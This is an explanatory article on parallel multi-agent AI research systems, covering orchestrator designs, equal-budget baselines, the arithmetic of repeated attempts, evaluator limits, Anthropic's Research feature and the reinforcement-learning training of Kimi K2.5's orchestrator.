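# Parallel AI research systems: when many model instances achieve what one does not

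## What parallel AI research systems are and how a gain is measured

A parallel AI research system runs many copies of a language model at the same time on one problem, then combines their outputs or picks the best of them. The problem may be a question to answer from the web, a program to write, an algorithm to speed up or a theorem to prove. The number of copies ranges from a handful to thousands. Builders of these systems often report large gains over a single copy. Those gains are hard to interpret because a system with more copies nearly always uses more computation too, and either the number of copies or the added computation could explain the better result.

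### The basic terms

Each running copy of the model is an instance, with its own input and output. An instance sees what another writes only if the system passes it along. Instances read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the computation a run uses is usually measured in tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens an instance can take into account at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its guide *Building multi-agent systems* that answers can get worse well before the window is full, as material from one part of a job accumulates and interferes with the next.

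An agent is an instance that works in a loop. It uses a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and decides on its next step. Anthropic's short definition, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) more formally defines an agent as having a model that reasons, a set of tool actions, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. After every step, the system adds the action and its result to the history, and trims the history once it outgrows the context window. By this definition, an agent that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent, since everything happens in one sequential loop.

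An evaluator is a program or procedure that scores or verifies a candidate result without human judgment. Examples include unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics, such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

### Three designs

In the most common design, a lead agent called the orchestrator divides the task, hands each part to a worker, and combines their reports. Many products call the workers subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a study of how to train models for this work, describes a typical arrangement in which the orchestrator keeps track of the whole investigation, can use tools itself, and sends out batches of written briefs, each of which starts a worker. Every worker begins with an empty context window and returns a report, so the orchestrator reads a few paragraphs where the worker may have read dozens of pages. Kim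 and colleagues call such a system centralized because messages run only between the orchestrator and the workers. Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions from the web, has this design.

In an evolving population, the system stores candidate solutions, usually programs, and generates new ones from them. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a sampler builds a prompt from earlier programs, a model writes a new program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and a database stores it and determines which programs go into later prompts. The company's 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, did the same for single functions. The model instances never exchange messages and influence one another only through the stored programs and their scores, so the design depends on an evaluator that can score thousands of candidates with little compute.

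In a coordinated group, which the press often calls a swarm, agents pursue a common goal and can read one another's messages or results. Kim and colleagues distinguish a decentralized form, in which every agent can message every other, from a hybrid form, which has an orchestrator but also allows some contact between workers. The largest published case is described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), in which about 10,000 agents resolved a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. In any such group, each message uses tokens to write and takes up room in the context window of every agent that reads it.

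In independent sampling, the system runs many attempts with no information shared between them and keeps the best. This is the simplest use of parallel instances and a useful baseline for more elaborate ones.

### What "parallelism helped" can mean

Four different claims go under this phrase, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

One possible gain is speed, measured in wall-clock time, the time from start to finish however many agents are running. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, adds up the time taken by all model calls and tool calls and divides the sum by the wall-clock time. If five workers are each busy for ten minutes and the run lasts twelve, the ratio is a little over four. The ratio shows how much of the work overlapped. It doesn't show that one agent would have needed fifty minutes, because one agent might have skipped much of that work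 and finished in fifteen. *From Delegation to Coordination* uses a similar ratio that counts steps instead of minutes and leaves out delays from slow tools and communication. In Anthropic's experience, multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks and often take longer overall.

Agents running in parallel may read more sources and try more angles than a single agent would. Anthropic considers this their main benefit, ahead of speed. A wider search may not produce a better answer, so someone has to check the answer's quality separately.

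A gain can also mean that the system solved a harder problem that a single run does not solve at all. The Navier–Stokes result is the obvious candidate. This kind of claim is the most impressive, but it is also the hardest to attribute to running agents in parallel, because doing so requires some evidence of what a single agent would have done with comparable resources.

Finally, the result may have been cheaper. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with tests that check whether a repair works. Five attempts per fault by an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per fault repaired 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models and prices are long out of date, but the comparison shows that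 repetition can save money when each attempt is cheap enough and a test can identify the successful ones.

### Three baselines

A gain is always a gain over something, and the size of it depends heavily on the choice.

The natural baseline for a user is one ordinary run, in which a single agent works until it declares itself finished. Comparing the parallel system with this baseline shows whether switching on the parallel mode improves the result, but not why, because the parallel system usually had several times the budget.

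An equal-budget comparison removes that advantage by giving a single run the same total number of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that extra computation confounds many reported multi-agent gains. When they equalised the budget on questions that require chaining several facts together, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs at all but the smallest budget.

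The studies do not share a definition of "equal." Tran and Kiela count thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. Kim and colleagues match the maximum number of steps. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares dollars at list price, where an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token. A system whose ten workers all read the same long document looks much more economical when measured in thinking tokens than in dollars.

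A single agent also tends to stop long before it has spent a large budget. For some of their experiments, Lyu and colleagues therefore had the system tell the agent, each time it stopped, how much time remained and ask it to continue. For the largest budgets, nobody can run the single-agent baseline. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, and a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years to write that many.

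The remaining baseline is the same number of independent runs. It keeps the parallelism but removes the division of labour and the communication, so a difference between this baseline and the full system is evidence about coordination. Kim and colleagues include an independent design in their comparisons for this purpose. Coordinated agents spend additional tokens on messages, so matching the number of runs does not necessarily match the token budget. The independent runs also need a sensible way of choosing among their answers, or the comparison will overstate the benefit of coordination.

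An invented example shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Suppose a laboratory tries four set-ups on the same 100 research questions.

| Set-up | Tokens per question | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 100,000 | 50 |
| One run with the same total tokens | 1,000,000 | 70 |
| Ten independent runs, best answer kept | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| Orchestrator with nine workers | 1,000,000 | 65 |

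The orchestrator and its workers beat one ordinary run by 15 answers, which could accurately be reported as a 30% improvement. They lose by 5 answers to a single agent given the same million tokens. The extra tokens helped, but splitting them among ten agents helped less than giving them all to one. The system still beats ten independent runs by 5 answers, so coordination added something that repetition alone did not. It may also be the better choice for a user in a hurry, because the long single run could take ten times as long as the ordinary one.

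Lyu and colleagues measured a real case with the same pattern. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 30 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which an agent builds a Python library from a written specification and hidden tests score the result. One agent working alone passed 67.7% of the tests on average, in 27 minutes and for $3.02. The version with parallel workers scored higher and finished sooner, passing 70.6% in 19 minutes, but it cost $11.56. When both versions were cut off at $3, the single agent scored 67.1% and the parallel version 31.5%.

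That last figure is slightly unfair to the workers, because the $3 cutoff came about a quarter of the way through a job they had not planned to fit that budget. But the single agent was ahead at nearly every budget tested. The time saving was also specific to that benchmark. On ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program and pass only once its parts are connected, the two versions took about 40 minutes each. Small differences also need caution, because two ProgramBench runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the average gap between working alone and working with subagents.

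### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For independent attempts, elementary probability gives the gain to expect. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent solves a problem once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01), the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. With 500 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 0.0066, and the chance of success is about 99%. Many weak attempts can therefore solve a problem that looks out of reach for one. But the returns shrink quickly. The first attempt adds one percentage point to the chance of success, the hundredth adds about 0.37 of a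 point, and the five-hundredth adds less than 0.01.

The formula gives the chance of a usable success only if the attempts fail independently and something can recognise a success.

Separate runs are less independent than they may seem. Even if they exchange no messages, they share a model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and often the same prompt and sources. Some problems may be beyond that model, and an average success rate hides this. If 100 problems each have a 0.01 chance of being solved on a single attempt, 500 attempts at each will solve about 99 of them. If half have a 0.02 chance and the other half have none, the average is still 0.01, but 500 attempts at each will solve only about 50.

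Real problem sets look more like the uneven case. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined an older small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time. The formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems. The measured rates for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar also found that a second model, Gemma-7B, failed on largely the same problems, which limits the gain from switching models for some of the attempts. Brown and colleagues saw the same shortfall on SWE-bench Lite, where DeepSeek's model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. If the faults had been equally difficult, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. The formula does not describe agents in a coordinated group, because they read one another's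 work and so are not independent even in principle.

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The share a system finally answers correctly can be lower, because the system must also recognise which attempt succeeded. The two shares are nearly equal when a proof checker or good tests can identify a correct attempt, but they can differ widely otherwise. On MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share answered correctly using the best of the usual selection methods, such as taking the most frequent answer, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

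Iyengar derives how much an imperfect evaluator costs. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. However many attempts it makes, its chance of being right can never exceed

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.01 and an evaluator that wrongly accepts one in a hundred bad answers, the ceiling is about 50%. The chance of success falls from 63% to 44% at 100 attempts, and from 99% to 50% at 500. More attempts cannot raise the ceiling, but reducing false acceptances to one in a thousand bad answers raises it to 91%.

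## Judging whether a task will reward parallel work

Adding agents improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others, and a builder can often predict which before running the system. Four properties of the task matter most: whether its parts can be done without one another's results, whether the material exceeds one context window, whether a person or program can check the result, and how well a single agent already does. Skipping this assessment can waste a lot of effort. Anthropic has seen teams work for months on an elaborate multi-agent system and then find that a better prompt for one agent did just as well.

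### Four properties to check

The first thing to check is whether the parts of the task are independent. If part B needs the result of part A, the agent on B must either wait, which removes the parallelism, or guess, which creates conflicts that someone has to fix later. Anthropic gives market research on Asia and on Europe as an example of a good division. Dividing the planning, writing and testing of the same piece of software is a bad one, because each stage depends on reasoning that the previous agent never passed on. When Anthropic assigned agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, they used more tokens on coordination than on the work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when paired up. A practical test is to write every agent's brief before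 any agent starts. If a brief has to leave a blank for another agent's answer, the parts are not independent.

The size of the material matters because of an argument that otherwise favours the single agent. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, M the messages that agents in a team pass on, and Y the correct answer. Tran and Kiela point out that if M is derived from C, it cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

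I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent that made perfect use of its context could therefore always do at least as well as the team. But real models use long contexts imperfectly, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that a real agent will match the team. It also doesn't apply when the workers together read more than one context window can hold, because no single agent has all of C.

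Dividing a long task among agents helps when fresh contexts prevent more errors than the handoffs introduce, and Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show how a builder can calculate this trade-off. Their example is an agent reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. They assume that the chance of an error at each step is about 1% for a fresh agent and rises with the length of the context, to 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. They also assume that handing over to a fresh agent with a short summary loses something essential about 2% of the time. With these figures, one agent completes 20 transactions without an error about 57% of the time, while four agents in succession, taking five transactions each, do so about 71% of the time. At 100 transactions, a single agent almost never succeeds,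 while a chain of twenty agents succeeds about 16% of the time.

Those numbers are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real ledger task with one model. They measured how accuracy fell with context length and how much each handoff lost, then predicted that splitting the work among agents doing five steps each would beat a single agent once the task reached about ten steps. The divided system won at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. Its agents worked one after another, so the gain came from fresh contexts, not parallelism. A builder whose only problem is an overfull context may need only a good summary and a restart, which many agent products now do automatically.

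An evaluator that accepts wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve, as Iyengar's formula shows. The ability to check answers also determines which kind of parallelism is available. A task that cannot be divided may still suit many complete attempts if something can pick out a good one. When a task can be divided, it helps if each part can be checked alone, because a check on the finished whole may reveal an error without showing which worker made it.

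The single agent's success rate limits how much parallel work can improve on it. At 95%, the most it can gain is five points, and coordination takes as much effort as it would at 30%. In the benchmark *ST-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific data analysis, a single GPT-5 agent scored 11 out of 100, and nine of ten multi-agent workflows scored higher, up to 32. Most of the gain came from the workflows more often producing realistic numbers that the benchmark could score. When they did, the best of them met about the same share of its targets as the single agent. Those workflows had also been trained, so the number of agents was not the only difference.

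### The largest controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues have tested these ideas more broadly than anyone else. They compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. The independent and decentralized teams had three agents each, and the centralized team had an orchestrator directing three workers. The decentralized agents debated for three rounds. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. There were 45 configurations on each of four benchmarks and 40 on each of the other two.

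| Benchmark | Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for an entry-level financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
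| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software faults | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which hides both a very large gain and a very large loss.

On Finance-Agent the centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the logs, one worker read regulatory news, another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn covered each thinly, which is why the team did better. PlanCraft is the opposite case. A single agent needed three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, place six blocks and craft it. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, so only one agent was doing necessary work.

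A task's subject can be a misleading guide to whether parallel work will help. On BrowseComp-Plus, the centralized team did no better than one agent and the independent team did 35% worse, even though web research sounds easy to divide. The independent team also had an unusual handicap, because the system joined its agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about independent sampling, in which the system keeps the best attempt.

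### What the teams spent

Kim and colleagues gave all arrangements the same tools and prompts and matched the maximum number of steps. They also report that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, a mean of 4,800 per trial, so the agents in a team had to split a budget that a single agent could use alone.

Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile with equal token use. The single agent and the centralized team succeeded about equally often, on 46.6% and 46.3% of tasks, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also note that the study describes no token limit enforced during each trial. Perhaps the researchers matched reasoning tokens on average, and the messages and repeated prompts added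 more. If so, the teams' losses on PlanCraft are even more convincing, because the teams lost despite using more tokens. Their gains on Finance-Agent are harder to attribute to teamwork, since the extra tokens may account for part of them.

The teams certainly took more turns. One agent needed 7.2 on average, the independent team 11.4, the decentralized team 26.1, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, with n as the number of agents:

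turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, so on a fixed budget each turn gets fewer tokens. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, too few tokens are left for adequate reasoning. That limit depends on the budget, which was very small here at 4,800 tokens.

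The study's best-known finding, as worded in its summary, is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for the decentralized team, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralized one. The 17.2 figure is an estimate, from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not a count of wrong answers. The independent team failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ranking is still informative. Factual errors rose by 4.6% in the independent team but fell by 22.7% on average in teams whose members checked one another's work. In those teams, they fell by 31.4% on Finance-Agent, where answers are often numbers that are easy to compare.

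### How much the predictive model explains

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given arrangement will perform. Its inputs are the language model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measurements of coordination such as message frequency and overlap between agents. Several terms combine two inputs to capture effects such as coordination adding more overhead when a task needs many tools.

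The predictions account for about 37% of the variation in success rates across configurations that the researchers left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). The earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported 0.513, so the fit became worse when the researchers added two more kinds of task. The detailed measurements contribute very little, since predictions based only on the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reach 0.360.

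The researchers report that their formula correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and a builder usually has a new task. When the team tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, but it never performed best.

The rule that practitioners quote most often, which comes from the same model, is that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt above that. On 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the weak GPT-5-nano solved 1 alone and 5 to 7 in the various teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and 6 to 11 in teams. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

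The 45% figure is not a reliable threshold. It comes from dividing the estimated general effect of adding agents by the estimated tendency of teams to help less as the single agent improves. The first estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The 15 correct predictions are based on 20 tasks per combination, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. They also use the best of four teams, which a builder cannot identify in advance. On Terminal-Bench, one agent averaged 34.4%, which is below 45%, yet the centralized team scored only 27.8%.

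Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In each team, an orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, a second agent operated the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The three shared a token limit, enforced by the software, of four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and tied in one. In two combinations the single agent scored 32.7% and 34.0%, clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without any token limit, one of these two teams matched the single agent by using 5.5 times its usual number of tokens, and the other stayed 10 points behind.

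This team was seriously flawed because its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and its database agent made only a quarter of the requested changes exactly as instructed. The experiment also divided one conversation by role, which left little to do in parallel. The experiment still shows that a low success rate is no reason to add agents when the work does not divide. Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the same planning and review steps and the same allowance as the team. In the telecoms case where the team had lost by 22 points, this agent scored 36% and the team 12%, which suggests that dividing the work, or the missing tool definitions, caused the team's lower score.

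### From thousands of tokens to millions

The main study, by Kim and colleagues, used a much smaller scale than current research systems do. Each agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote about 13 million tokens on average, roughly 2,700 times the reasoning budget of a whole trial in the study. The models Kim and colleagues tested are also well behind today's best.

Some findings probably depend on the small token budget. The researchers attribute the losses on PlanCraft partly to teams having too few tokens left for reasoning after sending messages. With a thousand times the budget, a message of a few hundred tokens would use a negligible share. Small trials also give a single agent little chance to fill its context window, which is one of the main reasons to divide work. The study may therefore underrate teams on long tasks.

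A larger budget doesn't make dependent steps independent, though. Yang and Shi allowed between about 17,000 and 300,000 output tokens per conversation, and their teams still lost. The contrast between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft is therefore the finding most likely to hold at scale. The 45% threshold and the limit of three or four agents are the least likely to hold. Better models also complicate the baseline check. They raise the single agent's success rate on any given task, which leaves less to gain, but they also lead people to attempt harder tasks, where the rate is low again. Only a trial on the task itself can show the current rate, and 20 examples are too few. With 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

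### Two worked examples

Suppose an analyst wants the number of employees at each of 100 companies, taken from their latest annual reports. No company's figure depends on another's, so agents can work on all of them at once. If a report averages 50,000 tokens, the full set comes to 5 million, and a single agent would have to discard most of what it read along the way. Each answer is one number with a page reference, which a second agent or a person can check in a minute. To test the single-agent baseline, the analyst can run one agent on the whole list and compare its accuracy on the first ten companies with its accuracy on the last ten. A clear drop means that fresh contexts will help. Without one, giving ten agents ten companies each will mainly save time.

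Even this task has a hidden dependence, because the workers must all count employees the same way. Some companies count part-time staff as full employees and others convert them to full-time equivalents, and ten workers may handle this difference inconsistently. The orchestrator has to define headcount in the briefs before the work starts.

Suppose a hospital wants a plan for moving a ward into a new building while the ward stays open. Each move determines which rooms are free for the next, so an agent can't plan step seven until the first six are settled. The room list and the rules may take up only a few thousand tokens, so they would fit easily in one agent's context. Dividing this plan among several agents would repeat the mistake of the PlanCraft teams.

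Parallel instances can still be useful here if ten agents each write a complete plan and a program can check the results, for example by confirming that no room ever holds two patients and that every patient has a bed each night. If a single attempt is valid 30% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will be valid about 97% of the time. If a single attempt is valid 80% of the time, running one and trying again only when it fails takes less compute. For a plan with hundreds of steps, the ledger results suggest that a relay is the better choice. Each agent takes a short stretch and passes the current state of the rooms to the next, which may make the plan more reliable but won't finish it any sooner.

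## Dividing a research question among worker agents

A request for the headcounts of 100 companies can be divided by company, but most research questions don't come with a ready-made division. An orchestrator has to work out the parts, write a brief for each worker, and judge from the workers' reports whether the question needs more work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a product that does this. It covers the Research feature, which can also search Google Workspace and other services a user has connected. The feature then used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old, but newer systems follow much the same procedure.

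### From the plan to the citations

The orchestrator starts by analyzing the question and writing a plan, which it saves to memory outside its context window. The system cuts material from the history when it exceeds the window's limit of 200,000 tokens. An orchestrator that lost its plan this way would have no record of which parts it had assigned or why.

The lead agent launches the workers, each of which receives only the information in its brief. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits on the task.

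The orchestrator typically starts three to five workers at once, and each worker calls three or more tools at once. This parallelism cuts research time on complex questions by up to 90% compared with doing the same work sequentially. Each worker runs the ordinary agent loop on its own part of the question. It starts with short, broad queries to find out what exists, then judges the quality of each result and what is still missing, and narrows the next query accordingly.

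*Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's engineering posts, puts a worker's typical report at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, condensed from tens of thousands. If a worker reads 50,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the orchestrator sees 3% of the material and can't tell what the worker left out. For long outputs such as code or tables, Anthropic suggests that workers save their results to files and return only the location, so that details aren't lost in a summary.

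The orchestrator combines the workers' reports and, if something is missing, can launch more workers or change the plan. The parts of the question therefore don't all have to be independent, because the briefs for a second round can use everything the first round found. For example, to find which suppliers a company's main competitors share, one round could identify the competitors and another could trace their suppliers.

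When the orchestrator decides it has enough information, it passes the findings and the draft report to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim. This step catches claims that have no source. It offers less protection against bad sources, because a false claim copied accurately from a web page will still get a citation that matches it.

### Finding every board member in a sector

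Anthropic gives the example of naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system with workers found the correct answers, but a single agent working through slow, sequential searches failed.

In *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, theaiengineer counts 65 companies on the list and expects at least 65 searches, plus a few hundred more to settle ambiguous names. As a rough estimate, suppose each company takes five tool calls and each call returns 3,000 tokens. The whole job then takes 975,000 tokens, nearly five times what the window could hold, and a single agent would fill its window at about the thirteenth company. After that, the system has to cut or summarise the history to make room. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, this compression loses information and makes later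 reasoning worse. In this task, that would leave directors off the list.

If ten workers took six or seven companies each, each worker would read about 100,000 tokens, which fits in its context window. With 11 directors per board, the full answer is 715 names. At ten tokens a name, the orchestrator would have roughly 7,000 tokens to assemble.

The brief for one of these workers might be to list the current directors of seven named companies in a table with each director's name, the company, and the web address and date of the source. It would specify the latest proxy statement (the document a company sends shareholders before they vote) or the company's own board page as the source, and exclude executives who don't sit on the board. Without the date, two workers could list boards from different years and nobody would notice.

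Dividing the list also reduces re-reading. At every step, a model processes its whole history again. If an agent makes n calls and each adds a tokens, the total it processes is

a × n(n + 1) / 2

A single agent that makes 325 calls, each adding 3,000 tokens to a context it rereads every time, would process about 159 million tokens, assuming its context window is large enough. Ten workers that each made a tenth of the calls would process about 16 million in total. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which narrows the price difference but doesn't remove it.

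Doubleword's *Agent Swarm*, a guide from a company that sells computation for running models, reports measured token use for a similar job, reading a large collection of files. A single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7% of the collection, and 95% of those came from resending its own history to the model. A group of workers, each reading its own files, covered the whole collection with 5.6 million. The single agent was a weak baseline, because clearing each file from its context after reading it would have saved most of those tokens. Still, the case is an exception to the usual pattern, in which using workers multiplies the total number of tokens.

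### The 90.2% result

Anthropic reports that an Opus 4 orchestrator with Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. Sonnet 4 was the smaller and cheaper model, so stronger workers can't explain the gain.

The company did not publish the questions, how many there were, the two scores, or the tokens each system used. The 90.2% figure is a relative improvement, so a rise from 10 to 19 points out of 100 and a rise from 50 to 95 would both fit it. If the evaluation has a maximum score, the single agent scored at most 52.6% of it, because 1.902 times anything higher would exceed the maximum. The workers therefore had a lot of room to improve on the single agent.

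The choice of questions probably matters as much. Anthropic found the largest advantage on breadth-first questions, which have several independent directions to pursue at once, and the board-member request is an extreme case. If such questions made up most of the evaluation, the result would overstate the benefit for an ordinary mix. The comparison also lacked a single agent allowed the same number of tokens, so it gives little evidence of how much of the gain came from dividing the work. On another test, Anthropic attributed most of the variation in scores to the number of tokens used.

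### What went wrong at first

In early versions, the orchestrator sometimes launched 50 workers for a simple question. It could not judge how much effort a question needed, so Anthropic added a scale to its prompt. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each. Complex research may get more than ten workers, provided each has a clearly separate responsibility.

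Vague briefs caused a different kind of waste. At first, the orchestrator could send an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker took this to mean the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025 because nobody had told them what the others were doing. The four-part brief was meant to fix this. Its limits on the task matter most here, because a worker that knows where its part ends is less likely to repeat another's work. Assigning each worker a period and an industry would have prevented both the misunderstanding and the duplication.

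Other agents kept searching for sources that didn't exist, or kept going after they had found enough. The effort scale also helps with this by giving workers a stopping point. Agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so the prompt now includes an instruction to start broad. Some also distracted each other with constant updates. In the design Anthropic describes, workers can't coordinate with each other, which prevents this distraction but also keeps them from warning each other about dead ends.

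Even a well-briefed worker will fail if it uses the wrong tool, for example by searching the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Anthropic told agents to check all the available tools first and to prefer specialised ones. It also had an agent try out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

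That last figure is the only one that measures the effect of a particular fix. Anthropic bases the effort scale and the four-part brief on its experience and gives no before-and-after scores for them, so a builder should treat the exact numbers as a starting point. They were set for mid-2025 models, and a current model may well need only ten calls for work that took three workers then.

### Waiting for the slowest worker

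The orchestrator in Anthropic's 2025 system waits for every worker in a round to finish before it does anything else, so it can't redirect a worker that has gone astray, and one slow search delays the entire system.

If nine workers finish in 4 minutes and the tenth takes 12, the round lasts 12 minutes. The ten workers do 48 minutes of work in total, so running them in parallel is only four times as fast as running them one after another. Adding workers also makes a delay more likely. If each has a 10% chance of getting stuck, at least one will get stuck in 41% of rounds with five workers, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

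A builder can reduce the delay by giving workers parts of similar size and a maximum number of steps. The builder can also let the orchestrator continue with nine reports and mark the tenth part as missing, which suits a list of companies better than an argument that depends on every part. According to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, the orchestrator in Moonshot's more recent Kimi K2.6 reassigns the work when a worker fails or stalls.

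The more thorough solution is asynchronous execution, in which the orchestrator reads each report as it arrives and launches new workers while others are still running. Anthropic had not adopted it in 2025 because the system becomes harder to keep consistent. If an early report changes the plan, some of the running workers are answering the wrong question, and the orchestrator has to work out which ones.

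### Training a model to delegate

Anthropic wrote instructions telling its orchestrator how to delegate. The alternative is to train the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards. The main public example is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other industrial system whose developer has disclosed training its orchestrator this way. OpenAI's Codex also runs software agents in parallel, but the survey found no public account of a training objective for coordinating them.

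*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the model's technical report, describes two tools that the orchestrator has besides search, browsing and code. One creates a worker with a name and a standing description of its role. The other assigns a task to a worker, which sends back a single message when it is done. Launching a worker is an action like any other, so training can make it more or less frequent.

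Training updates only the orchestrator. The workers are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training treats their reports as part of the environment, like search results. The workers are frozen because the final score is poor evidence of how well any one of them did. An answer can be correct despite a useless report, or wrong because of one bad report among ten good ones. With the workers frozen, training only has to improve how the orchestrator assigns tasks. To save computation, the team began with small models as workers and later switched to larger ones.

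The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (workers launched) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The λ here are weights, unrelated to the parallelism exponent. The first term rewards launching workers, to prevent what the team calls serial collapse, in which an orchestrator does tolerably well working alone and never learns to delegate. But with this reward, the orchestrator may launch dozens of workers with nothing useful to do. Training could then produce the same failure as in Anthropic's system, which launched 50 workers for a simple question. The second term counters this by rewarding subtasks that workers complete. The team reduced both weights to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

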